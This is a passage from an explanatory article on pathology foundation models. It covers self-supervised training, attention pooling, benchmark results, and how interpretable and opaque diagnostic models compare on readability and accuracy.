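The tokens then pass through a series of layers, 12 in the smaller versions. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others (self-attention), and the weights depend on what the tokens contain. A token that began as the colours of one square can therefore come to reflect the crowding of nearby nuclei or the edge of a gland. The class token from the last layer usually serves as the embedding, and its length depends on the network's design. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Histopathology Foundation Models for Kidney Digital Pathology Images* (2026) lists an embedding of 1,536 numbers for H-optimus-1, a network with 1.1 billion parameters.

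### Photographs, slides and fine-tuning

Researchers long embedded tissue using networks trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs. They removed the network's final layer and used the rest. The edges and textures learned from photographs were useful for slides too. *Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn Visual Concepts in Histopathology* (Chen and Krishnan, 2022) compared such a network with one trained on two million unlabelled patches of breast cancer, testing how well each could tell ductal from lobular cancer. With all the labelled slides, the AUC was 0.884 for the ImageNet network and 0.886 for the tissue network. With a quarter of them, it was 0.756 for the ImageNet network and 0.809 for the tissue network. The advantage with few labels is plausible but uncertain, because results varied widely between test groups, the two networks had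 different designs, and the tissue network had trained on unlabelled patches from the same collection that supplied the test slides.

Self-supervised training on slides has since become the standard approach. Researchers train the network once, freeze its weights and fit a simple classifier to the embeddings for each new task. One such classifier, the linear probe, computes a single weighted sum per diagnosis and needs few labelled cases.

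Fine-tuning changes the network's weights as well. *iBOT* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet from a linear probe on a frozen network and 84.0% after fine-tuning. The same design trained from scratch on the labels reached 81.8%. But ImageNet has over a million labelled photographs, and a hospital may have a few hundred labelled slides. With so few slides, adjusting all the weights may fit the network to their peculiarities instead of the disease.

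Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation and limits how much can change. Usuyama, Valanarasu and colleagues (2026) used it in *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* to teach a small pathology network to predict protein maps from H&E slides. Changing a 384 × 384 table of weights directly means adjusting 147,456 numbers. LoRA keeps this table fixed and adds to it the product of a 384 × 8 table and an 8 × 384 table, which together have 6,144 adjustable numbers.

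### Learning without labels

Early self-supervised pathology networks mostly used contrastive learning, which pulls together the embeddings of two versions of one image and pushes apart those of different images. Tissue fits this poorly, as Chen and Krishnan point out, because a batch may consist largely of near-identical patches of benign tissue that the method nevertheless pushes apart. According to *A Clinical Benchmark of Public Self-Supervised Pathology Foundation Models* (2024), developers moved to a method called DINO and then to its successor, DINOv2. DINO trains a network by self-distillation, as follows:

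1. Cut two random crops ("views") from one patch, resize them, and flip, blur or recolour each at random.
2. Give one view to a network called the student and the other to a network called the teacher, which has the same design but different weights.
3. Have each network spread a probability of 1 over a large set of categories that nobody has defined.
4. Adjust the student's weights so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.
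5. Move the teacher's weights a little towards the student's, and repeat with another patch.

The quantity that step 4 reduces is the cross-entropy,

L = −Σ p_teacher × ln(p_student).

Suppose there are three categories, and the teacher outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) while the student outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The loss is 0.89, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the student matched the teacher. In step 5, the new teacher weights are λ times the old ones plus (1 − λ) times the student's. Caron and colleagues start λ at 0.996, so at first each step moves the teacher's weights 0.4% of the way toward the student's. This makes the teacher a running average of past students, and Caron and colleagues found that it performed better than the current student throughout training.

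The two networks could also match perfectly by giving the same output for every patch. To prevent this collapse, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs so that no one category dominates, and sharpens the outputs so that the probabilities don't become equal.

The student also receives several small crops and is trained to match the teacher's output for a large one. Chen and Krishnan think this suits pathology. A small crop of a photograph may contain only colour and texture, but a small crop of tissue can contain a cell and its surroundings, which are informative about the larger patch.

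DINOv2 adds a second training task, taken from iBOT. The teacher receives the whole view, while the student receives it with some squares hidden and must reproduce the teacher's output for each hidden square. DINO's task mainly trains the class token, and iBOT's trains the tokens of individual squares.

The random changes determine what the network learns to ignore. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) vary the haematoxylin and eosin colours separately to make their network, also called HERO, less sensitive to staining differences between laboratories. Cropping may be less helpful because, in principle, it discourages the class token from recording absolute nuclear size. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) gives 32% of the image area as the usual minimum for a large crop. Enlarging a crop of that area to full size makes a nucleus about 1.8 times as wide as in an uncropped view, yet the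 training rewards equal outputs for both. The class token could still record nuclear size relative to neighbouring cells.

### From patches to a slide

A slide contains thousands of patches but usually has only one label. The largest brain tumour slide in Usuyama and colleagues' tests yielded 31,469. Multiple-instance learning trains on such slides by pooling the patch embeddings into one. A plain average can drown a small tumour in normal tissue, and taking the maximum of each coordinate keeps only extremes. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average whose weights the program learns:

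z = Σ a_k h_k

a_k = exp(wᵀ tanh(V h_k)) / Σ_j exp(wᵀ tanh(V h_j))

Here h_k is the embedding of patch k, a_k is its attention weight and z is the embedding of the slide. V and w are learned weights, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. Dividing by the sum over all patches makes the attention weights add up to one.

This example uses three patches with invented embeddings of two numbers each, and it sets V = (1, −1) and w = 1. Each patch's score before squeezing is its first number minus its second.

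| Patch | Embedding h | V h | tanh | exp | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.0, 0.4) | −1.4 | −0.885 | 0.413 | 0.116 |
| 2 | (0.2, 1.0) | −0.8 | −0.664 | 0.515 | 0.145 |
| 3 | (1.5, −0.5) | 2.0 | 0.964 | 2.622 | 0.739 |

The first coordinate of the slide embedding, z₁, is 0.116 × (−1.0) + 0.145 × 0.2 + 0.739 × 1.5 = 1.02, and the second, z₂, is −0.18. If the final classifier applies the logistic function to −1 + 2z₁ + z₂, the probability of cancer is 70%. A plain average of the three patches would have given 44%.

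The program learns V, w and the final classifier together from the slide labels, so nobody needs to mark the tumour. But in a slide of 10,000 patches, one patch receives half the total weight only if its score exceeds the others' by about 9.2, so a tiny tumour is still hard to detect. The formula also ignores where the patches lie, so shuffling them would not change the diagnosis. Some newer models therefore include a second network, trained on whole slides, that relates each patch to the rest before pooling.

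### Foundation models in late 2026

The table lists some leading patch-level models. Most of the sizes come from *CellPath-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The sizes for Atlas 2 come from *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026) and a press release by its developer, Aignostics (2026).

| Model | Adjustable weights | Training material | Origin of the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2 | 632 million | 350,000 slides | Mass General Brigham |
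| Virchow2 | 632 million | 3.1 million slides | Memorial Sloan Kettering |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1.1 billion | 171,000 slides | Providence hospitals |
| H-optimus-1 | 1.1 billion | 1 million slides | private archive |
| HERO | 1.1 billion | 575,000 slides | Caris Life Sciences |
| Atlas 2 | about 2 billion | 5.5 million slides | Charité, LMU Munich, Mayo Clinic |
| CONCH v1.5 | 306 million | images with text | mixed sources |

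Unlike the others, CONCH learns to match images with their captions. Its first version used 1.17 million pairs. Tempus' *pFM*, a catalogue of the company's models, also lists a larger, proprietary Virchow2G with 1.8 billion weights. The same catalogue includes PRISM2, which is unrelated to the leukaemia method PRISM. It takes whole slides as input and answers questions about them in words. Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues (2026) introduced PRISM2 in *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue*. Nearly all these models learned from tissue sections, and there are separate foundation models for loose cells.

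The diagnostic scores of deep networks depend heavily on the task. Usuyama and colleagues tested several models on prostate grading and on distinguishing 30 types of brain tumour. Li and colleagues averaged results over 39 slide-level tasks, which include predicting mutations and survival as well as diagnosis.

| Model | Prostate grade (weighted kappa) | 30 brain tumour types (balanced accuracy) | Average over 39 tasks |
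|---|---|---|---|
| GigaPath | 0.965 | 74.1% | 0.649 |
| GigaPath-Flash | 0.947 | 70.5% | not tested |
| TITAN (built on CONCH v1.5) | 0.942 | 75.7% | not tested |
| UNI2 | 0.939 | 67.8% | 0.665 |
| UNI | 0.935 | 64.6% | 0.655 |
| Virchow2 | not tested | not tested | 0.643 |
| HERO | not tested | not tested | 0.673 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of each class's sensitivity, so rare tumours count as much as common ones. Weighted kappa penalizes an error by the square of its distance from the true grade, so a miss by one prostate grade counts a twenty-fifth as much as a miss by five. The same model can look excellent on one measure and mediocre on the other. In another benchmark that Li and colleagues report, UNI2's balanced accuracy on the same prostate collection was only 65.7%, though differences in the test set-up may explain part of the contrast.

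The rankings are also tentative, since each team's own model family had the best average in its own comparison. GigaPath beat UNI2 in the first comparison but lost to it in the second, where Li and colleagues used only GigaPath's patch network. Usuyama and colleagues ran each model once on a single split of the cases. More slides no longer guarantee a better score, and Li and colleagues describe diminishing returns from both larger archives and larger networks. HERO and UNI2 scored almost equally on tumour grading (0.947 and 0.948) and on subtyping (0.693 and 0.696). HERO's lead came from predicting mutations, treatment response and survival, for which pathologists have no direct visual criteria.

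### What an embedding records about single cells

A network can grade a slide well from the general texture of the tissue while encoding little about individual cells. CellPath-Bench tests for this. Zhao and colleagues used 25 tissue sections from 11 organs, containing 7,079,283 cells whose gene activity had been measured individually with Xenium. They derived each cell's type from this activity, so the labels do not depend on a pathologist's reading of the H&E image. They then froze 30 networks and trained a linear probe to predict each cell's type from the tokens at the centre of its nucleus. For comparison, they trained another probe on the average of all the tokens in the patch.

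The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all cell types equally. The probes were trained on one region of a section and tested on the rest.

| Network | Nine types, at the nucleus | Nine types, patch average | Three types, at the nucleus | Three types, patch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-1 | 36.7% | 27.0% | 56.9% | 47.8% |
| UNI2 | 36.4% | 26.6% | 56.4% | 47.4% |
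| Virchow2 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 55.9% | 46.0% |
| CONCH v1.5 | 34.3% | 26.2% | 54.5% | 47.1% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 31.8% | 26.3% | 53.0% | 47.2% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L (general images) | 30.4% | 24.3% | 51.3% | 45.4% |

Features read at the nucleus scored higher than features averaged over the patch in all 30 networks, so the networks keep information about individual cells, and averaging loses some of it. But the patch average, which is the same for every cell in a patch, still scored 27.0 points on nine cell types with H-optimus-1, compared with 36.7 for features read at the nucleus. Much of the score therefore reflects the kind of tissue around a cell. Even the features read at the nucleus include some information about the surroundings, because self-attention has already mixed the tokens.

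Prov-GigaPath had the best prostate score in Usuyama and colleagues' test, but here it scored slightly lower than a network with 21 million weights. Good slide-level diagnosis therefore appears to be weak evidence that a network captures detailed cell-level information. When Zhao and colleagues trained the probes on ten organs and tested them on the eleventh, the best nine-type score was 24.0%. They warn against comparing that figure directly with the within-section scores because the training and test cells differ.

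The scores may be low because some cell types that differ in their genes look alike in H&E, or because a linear probe misses information that a more complex classifier could extract. But Zhao and colleagues chose the 25 sections, out of 52, in which another program's reading of the nuclei agreed best with the genes, which probably raised the scores. The benchmark tests only cell type, so a network could do well on it without preserving nuclear area or membrane irregularity accurately enough for a diagnosis.

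### Where the opacity enters

The final classifier can be as simple as the logistic regression used with measured features, but its terms are harder to check. A pathologist can dispute "6 × nucleus-to-cell ratio" by measuring the cell again, but can't do the same for "6 × coordinate 217" because training never tied coordinate 217 to a property of tissue.

Good diagnostic performance does not give the coordinates a meaning either. The classifier in the three-patch example computes −1 + 2z₁ + z₂. If the embedding instead consisted of the sum s = z₁ + z₂ and the difference d = z₁ − z₂, the classifier −1 + 1.5s + 0.5d would give every slide exactly the same probability. An embedding of 1,536 numbers can be rearranged like this in endless ways, and nobody can tell from the diagnoses which arrangement, if any, corresponds to things that a pathologist would name. Researchers have tried to recover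 nameable features from embeddings with an additional kind of network called a sparse autoencoder.

Different networks also arrange the same patches differently. In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Mishra and Lotter (2025) measured the distances between patches in six pathology models and checked whether patches far apart in one were also far apart in another. The most similar pair, UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath, had a rank correlation of only 0.555. The distances also depended much more on the slide than on the disease. In UNI2, two patches from one slide were closer together than two from different slides about 88% of the time, whereas two patches from the same cancer type were closer than two from different types only about 57% of the time. A classifier can still find the disease by weighting the right directions in the embedding,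 but the distance between two patches is a poor guide to whether they show the same disease.

A program can colour the slide by attention weight to show which patches counted most, but the colours don't show whether a patch counted for or against cancer, or whether the reason was its nuclei, its glands or a fold in the tissue. Ilse and colleagues recommend attention weights for pointing doctors to regions of interest, but call them only a proxy for a score of each patch. In the three-patch example, changing the third embedding from (1.5, −0.5) to (0.5, −1.5) lowers the probability of cancer from 70% to 21%. The third patch dominates the result in both cases. The first number minus the second is still 2.0, so the patch's attention weight is still 0.739 and the coloured map looks identical.

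## What makes a pathology model interpretable

Researchers often use "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" interchangeably, so a paper may call a model interpretable because it is a short formula or because it comes with a heatmap. One such heatmap, the attention map, is a kind of explanation, but if it stays the same when the diagnosis changes, it doesn't show how the network reached its diagnosis.

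### What each term describes

Innani and colleagues, writing for the computational pathology group of MICCAI, a society for medical image computing, distinguish interpretability, explainability and transparency. Interpretability applies to the model and is the degree to which a person can see how input leads to output from the model's structure, learned parts or outputs alone. Explainability applies to something delivered with the output, such as a heatmap, a set of scores or a written rationale. Transparency applies to the whole system and concerns what the maker discloses about the design, the training patients and the known failures.

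A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a vendor may supply a heatmap for every slide but keep its training data secret, and a foundation model may be fully public but have billions of weights that nobody can follow. Older papers use the words differently. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses "transparency" for roughly what Innani and colleagues call interpretability.

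Innani and colleagues recognise two ways for a model to be interpretable. Its structure may be readable, as in a logistic regression that predicts tumour grade from nuclear area, gland density and the number of dividing cells. Or it may be a complex network whose output a pathologist can recognise, such as the outline of a nucleus. The second category is broad enough to include networks that output a Gleason grade, the standard grade for prostate cancer, and by that standard almost any diagnostic network would qualify. A pathologist can check a grade only by grading the slide again, which does not show how the network reached it. Readable outputs are more useful as intermediate steps, which a person can inspect before the program reaches a diagnosis.

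*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines an interpretable model as one whose form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what is known in the field. A black box is a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand, and an explanation of it is usually a second model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, Rudin argues, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. Even a model that closely imitates another may reach its predictions for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret score that US courts use to predict reoffending. If the score were based only on age and criminal record, a simple model that includes race could still imitate it, because age and criminal record are both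 correlated with race.

Rudin would call a short but secret formula a black box, while Innani and colleagues would call it interpretable but not transparent. Both agree that interpretability comes in degrees, and Lipton offers two tests that help place a model on that scale. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.

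### The same formula with 12 features and with 607

*Pathologist-interpretable breast cancer subtyping and stratification from AI-inferred nuclear features* (Barman, Dhruba and colleagues, 2025) describes EXPAND, a program that predicts which of three treatment-relevant subtypes a breast tumour belongs to. EXPAND measures the length, width, area, perimeter, eccentricity and circularity of the cancer nuclei. The mean and standard deviation of each give 12 features, which pathologists chose unanimously because they match the nuclear part of standard breast grading. An L1-regularized logistic regression combines them. Each feature has a plain meaning, and a person can add up the 12 terms with a calculator.

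Even so, EXPAND is less simple than it sounds. It has one classifier per subtype, and for patients from other hospitals it averages five versions of each, trained on different parts of the data. Tracing one diagnosis in full can therefore involve 180 weights, although the L1 penalty may set some to zero. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

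The weights are also easy to misread, because area, perimeter, length and width all grow with nuclear size. A weight describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. At a fixed area, a nucleus can gain perimeter only by becoming longer or more jagged, so the weight on perimeter reflects shape more than size. Lipton warns that adding or removing other inputs can even change a weight's sign. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower flu risk depending on whether the model includes old age.

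Barman and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on 607 features from *Human-interpretable image features derived from densely mapped cancer pathology slides* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Some of these features, such as the density of lymphocytes in cancer tissue, are as easy to understand as nuclear area. Others, such as the fractal dimension of the tissue around a tumour, are features that pathologists do not estimate. Barman and colleagues object that many features labelled "human-interpretable" do not match how pathologists assess tissue.

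A large number of features makes a model harder to interpret, because many small terms can together outweigh the largest ones. Suppose an average patient scores 0 and a particular patient's ten largest terms add up to 2, which alone would give a probability of 88%. If each of the other 597 terms subtracts only 0.005, the total is −0.985 and the probability is 27%. A reader who saw only the ten largest terms would expect the wrong diagnosis. For their own models, Diao and colleagues reported the weights in clusters of correlated features, some with dozens of members. Where a cluster's strongest feature was "difficult to interpret", they displayed a more readable one with a weight within a factor of five. They disclosed the substitution, but in those cases the chart did not name the cluster's strongest feature.

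### Boosted trees explained by SHAP

Shankar and colleagues' lymphoma program applies boosted trees to 1,595 numbers per patient. Boosting adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the trees before it. A person can read one small tree, but a feature's effect in the whole model depends on branches across all the trees. Shankar and colleagues call the program interpretable and explain its predictions with SHAP.

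Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP as a way of dividing one prediction among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together:

1. Start from the model's average prediction over a background group of patients.
2. Reveal the patient's features one at a time and record how far each one moves the expected prediction.
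3. Do this for every possible order and average each feature's movements.

In symbols, feature j receives

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where p is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features without j, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known.

An invented model, A, gives a 70% probability of an aggressive lymphoma if the nuclei are both large and irregular, and 30% otherwise. Half of the background patients have large nuclei and, independently, half have irregular nuclei, so the average prediction is 40%. The calculation for a patient with both signs is as follows.

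| Order | Size adds | Irregularity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Size first | 50 − 40 = 10 points | 70 − 50 = 20 points |
| Irregularity first | 70 − 50 = 20 points | 50 − 40 = 10 points |
| Average (SHAP value) | 15 points | 15 points |

The values account for the whole prediction, since 40 + 15 + 15 = 70. Now suppose another model, B, predicts 10% with neither sign, 40% with one and 70% with both. Its average is also 40%, and its SHAP values for this patient are also 15 and 15. Suppose a pathologist finds that the segmentation program merged touching nuclei and that the real outlines are smooth. Model A's prediction drops to 30% and model B's to 40%. Subtracting the 15 points for irregularity would give 55%, which is wrong for both models.

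SHAP is a post hoc explanation even when every feature has a familiar name, because a separate procedure computes the values after training, and models that work differently can produce the same values. Familiar names make the explanation readable, but they don't make the trees any easier to follow. For a plain weighted sum, though, SHAP only restates the weights. In the invented single-cell model, with the ordinary cell as background, it gives the same contributions to the score that a reader can calculate directly.

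*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for trees without going through every combination of features. Rudin's complaint about inexact imitations therefore doesn't quite apply here. "Summaries of predictions", a name Rudin proposes for such methods, describes the result better.

Exact values can still mislead. *MinShap* (2026) shows that a feature can receive credit even if it adds nothing once the others are known, and *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) constructs models in which the features that determine the prediction receive none. When features are correlated, it also matters how the program fills in the features it has not yet revealed. It can use values from the whole background group or only from patients who resemble this one, and according to *Local Additive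 Feature Attribution* (2026), the two choices can produce contradictory explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining a model with a different random seed can change which feature ranks first, and found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Among the lymphoma features, mean radius, minor axis length and area all measure nuclear size, so the credit SHAP assigns can shift between them. Shankar and colleagues also added up the SHAP values within groups such as "nuclear size". These totals should be steadier, because credit that moves from radius to area stays within the group.

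Their list of influential features also lets readers question whether a feature makes diagnostic sense, which they could not do if the features had no names. The top 20 nuclear features included orientation, the angle of a nucleus relative to the image. The average angle depends on how the tissue happened to lie on the slide and should have no diagnostic meaning, though the spread of angles might show whether neighbouring nuclei line up.

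### An opaque network beneath a readable formula

EXPAND's 12-term formula also depends on a deep network, because HoVer-Net draws the outlines of the nuclei. Nobody can follow why HoVer-Net puts a border where it does, but a pathologist can check the outline against the tissue. A network that goes straight from pixels to subtype gives the pathologist no such intermediate result to check.

Two segmentation programs can give different values for a feature with the same name. Barman and colleagues first took their features from proprietary software by the company PathAI, then recomputed them with HoVer-Net so that others could use the program. The two versions ranked patients similarly on five of the six measurements (correlations above 0.8), but the correlation for the standard deviation of circularity was only 0.47. A reader who knows a feature's formula and weight may therefore still not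 know exactly what it measures.

The network also determines which nuclei are measured. EXPAND measures only those that HoVer-Net labels as cancer, in the quarter of image tiles where they are most common. Diao and colleagues report that their networks misclassified some smooth muscle cells as fibroblasts in one form of stomach cancer, so the "fibroblast density" for that cancer included muscle cells. A pathologist could catch that error on an overlay of the cell labels. Macrophage labels are harder to check because pathologists struggle to identify macrophages with H&E alone.

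### Hand-crafted features that nobody recognises

Texture statistics are an exception to the usual view, stated in the review *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* (2022), that hand-crafted features are "typically more interpretable". Anyone can recompute co-occurrence contrast from its formula, but pathologists do not think in squared brightness differences between pixels. If a program reports a contrast of 4.1 where 2.3 is normal, a pathologist has no estimate of their own to compare it with, and the cause might be clumped chromatin, a notched membrane or a sharper scanner. Lipton notes that "highly engineered" inputs can make a model fail the test of decomposability. Barman and colleagues left texture out of their 12 features although it was available.

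"Hand-crafted" describes how a feature was made, so a hand-crafted feature may not be interpretable. Texture statistics are still easier to examine than the coordinates of an embedding, because their definitions stay the same when a model is retrained and a researcher can draw test images to see what raises their values.

A linear classifier trained on embeddings has a readable formula, but its inputs have no clear meaning to a reader. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, trained such a classifier on embeddings from the foundation model UNI. They then generated images that maximised the score for each of nine bowel tissue classes, and asked four pathologists to name the classes. The pathologists agreed well on real images (Fleiss' kappa 0.75) but poorly on the generated ones (0.31). Adipose tissue and other distinctive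 classes remained recognisable, so the generated images help somewhat, but they don't reliably show what each embedding coordinate represents.

### A deep network with a heatmap

Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that mattered most to a prediction. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) tested several kinds of heatmap on three networks that detect breast cancer in lymph nodes. One test measured how much the heatmap overlapped the tumour area that pathologists had outlined. The other measured how faithfully the heatmap reflected the network's prediction, by masking the highest-ranked pixels and recording how far the predicted probability fell.

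GradCAM++, which weights the activity in one of the network's late layers by its influence on the result, had the best overlap (0.52). SHAP, applied to pixels, came third on overlap (0.46) but first on faithfulness. The map that looks most convincing to a pathologist is therefore not necessarily the most faithful to the network. Da Silva measured overlap only on tumour patches that the networks had classified correctly, so the figures do not measure how convincing a map looks when the network is wrong.

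Even a faithful heatmap, like an attention map, shows only location. da Silva's maps concentrated on enlarged, irregular nuclei, which is encouraging, but they can't show whether the network responded to the size, the outline or the chromatin. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. *ReaMIL* (2026) notes that the patches with high attention may not be enough to reproduce the prediction alone.

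Attention weights are a borderline case, because the network computes them itself. Innani and colleagues call them partially interpretable but say they should be tested in the same way as post hoc explanations. They recommend altering the highlighted region and running the network again. They prefer blurring the region or filling it with neighbouring tissue to blanking it out, because a blank square doesn't resemble anything on a real slide. Heatmaps are better at exposing crude mistakes, such as a network responding to pen marks or tissue folds.

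### What a reader can check

The table shows which steps a person can inspect in each kind of model.

| Model | Outline | Measurement | Weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of 12 outline features | Compare with the tissue | Measure the nuclei again | Read each one, allowing for overlapping features | Recalculate by hand |
| Weighted sum of 607 features | Compare cell and tissue labels with the slide | Recount cells; recompute complex features by program | Read in groups | Recalculate by program |
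| Boosted trees on 1,595 features, with SHAP | Compare with the tissue | Measure size and shape again; recompute texture by program | None; SHAP gives credit for one patient at a time | Change a feature and rerun |
| Weighted sum of an embedding | None | None | A number attached to no named feature | Recalculate from the embedding |
| Deep network with a heatmap | None | None | None | Diagnose the slide independently, or alter regions and rerun |

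When a patient's features summarize many thousands of nuclei, nobody can check every outline, but a pathologist can check a random sample. If the pathologist inspects 100 outlines and finds none wrong, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time. The sample can also reveal a consistent error, which averaging over many nuclei would not remove.

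If the outlines are consistently one pixel too wide, for instance, the reader can correct the areas and perimeters, recalculate the 12-term sum and see whether the diagnosis changes. With boosted trees, the reader can make the same correction but must rerun the program to see its effect. A deep network that works directly from pixels has no measured area to correct, so the reader can only alter the image and see how the output changes.

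## What the accuracy cost is and how to measure it

The accuracy cost of an interpretable model is the performance a hospital gives up by insisting on one. Charts of this trade-off are common, but not all of them are based on measurements. A well-known chart from DARPA, a US military research agency, shows performance falling steadily as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no scale.

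### A definition

For a fixed task, patient population and number of labelled training cases m,

cost(m) = expected performance of the best opaque model − expected performance of the best interpretable model.

"Expected" means averaged over possible training sets of size m, because a lucky sample can make either model look better than it is. Performance can be accuracy, AUC or sensitivity at an agreed specificity. An accuracy cost of three points for grading prostate biopsies with 500 training cases is weak evidence of the cost with 50,000 cases, or for thyroid tumours. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the cost as a "price", which arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

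With unlimited training data, a model that uses measured cell features cannot be more accurate than a large enough deep network, so the accuracy cost cannot be negative. A program computes the features from the image, so they contain no information that the image lacks. The network could reach any diagnosis that the features allow, if necessary by learning to measure the nuclei itself. This assumes that both models receive the same image. A network given only a shrunken copy can be less accurate than a model that uses measurements made at full size.

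With few cases the cost can be negative. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain why without having to define interpretability. They assume only that someone can judge, without looking at the training cases, whether each possible classifier is interpretable. Training normally picks the classifier with the fewest training errors from a large set, and insisting on interpretability shrinks that set. The trained model's error then has two parts:

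- approximation error, which even the best classifier in the set would make
- estimation error, the extra error that arises because a limited sample led the training to a different classifier

Shrinking the set of classifiers can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer classifiers that fit the training cases by chance, but it can never reduce the approximation error.

In theory, estimation error is at most roughly √(d/m), where d measures the flexibility of the set of possible models and m is the number of training cases. For a weighted sum, d is the number of features plus one. That makes d 13 for the 12 features of Barman and colleagues' breast cancer program and 1,537 for an embedding of 1,536 numbers, so the embedding needs about 118 times as many cases for the same guarantee. This is a worst-case limit, and penalties on large weights usually make the real difference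 much smaller.

### The three parts of the cost

For measured cell features, the approximation error has two sources. The measurements leave out part of the image, and a simple classifier may not make full use of what remains. Together with the effect of scarce data, this gives

cost(m) = information lost in measuring + limits of the simple classifier − extra estimation error of the opaque model.

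Suppose the best possible classifier is right 95% of the time given the image and 92% given only the measured features, and the best simple classifier on those features is right 90% of the time. Replacing the image with measured features then loses three percentage points of accuracy, and using a simple classifier loses two more. Suppose also that having only m training examples lowers the opaque model's accuracy by 200/√m points and the interpretable model's by 50/√m.

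| Training cases | Opaque model | Interpretable model | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.0% | 85.0% | −10 |
| 900 | 88.3% | 88.3% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 93.0% | 89.5% | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5 |

Comparing the same two methods at different sample sizes can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. The sample size m counts only labelled cases, but a pathology foundation model that has already trained on a million unlabelled slides may need few labels, so it may match the interpretable model's accuracy at a smaller m. The interpretable model also benefits from outside data, since its segmentation network learned from nuclei that other people outlined.

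Dziugaite and colleagues note that when a flexible set of models contains a nearly perfect classifier, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to d/m instead of √(d/m). With m = 10,000 cases and constants ignored, a flexible set with d = 100 then has an estimation error of about 0.01. A simple set with d = 10 that contains no such classifier has an error of about 0.03, so it loses its usual advantage of lower estimation error.

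An interpretable model may also do badly only because the search failed to find a good rule. A short, readable rule may exist that no efficient algorithm can find, even though the same rule is easy to learn in a longer, less readable form.

### Separating the features from the classifier

A two-by-two experiment can estimate the first two parts. Researchers train a simple and a flexible classifier on the measured features, then do the same with learned features. If the measured features give much better results with the flexible classifier, the simple classifier was limiting accuracy. If the learned features still give better results when both sets are used with a flexible classifier, the measurements probably left out useful information. Scarce data affect all four results, so it helps to repeat the experiment with different numbers of training cases.

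*Gastric Cancer Image Classification* (Loddo, Usai and Di Ruberto, 2024) reports results that fit this design, from classifying small patches of stomach tissue as normal or cancerous. For measured features, the table uses local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel is lighter or darker than its neighbours. They were the paper's best measured features with a random forest. The learned features come from DenseNet-201, a network trained on everyday photographs. The simple classifiers are a decision tree and a weighted sum (a linear support vector machine), and the flexible one is a forest of 100 trees.

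| Accuracy | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured texture | 71.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% |
| Network features | 84.9% | 86.0% | 91.9% |

With measured texture, replacing a tree with the forest adds 8.4 points, and replacing the weighted sum with the forest adds 16.9. Switching to network features then adds another 12.4 points in both cases. The estimated loss from using a simple classifier therefore depends heavily on which one the researchers try. It also depends on the features. The weighted sum reached 75.9% with another measured set, which describes the overall distribution of brightness.

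These figures illustrate the method better than they measure the cost for pathology. Local binary patterns do not measure nuclei, and a tree trained on more than 26,000 patches may be too large to read. Loddo and colleagues also don't say whether they kept all patches from each slide together in either the training or the test data. If they did not, a model could gain accuracy by recognising the slide. Learned features might benefit more from this, since Mishra and Lotter found that embeddings group patches by slide much more strongly than by cancer type.

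### Rudin's argument that no trade-off is needed

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument rests on the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. If many different models are almost equally accurate, some of them are probably simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr gave this idea a formal basis in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that each ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set then contains a simple model. A set with room for four non-overlapping balls therefore contains at least four simple models that are nearly as good as the best.

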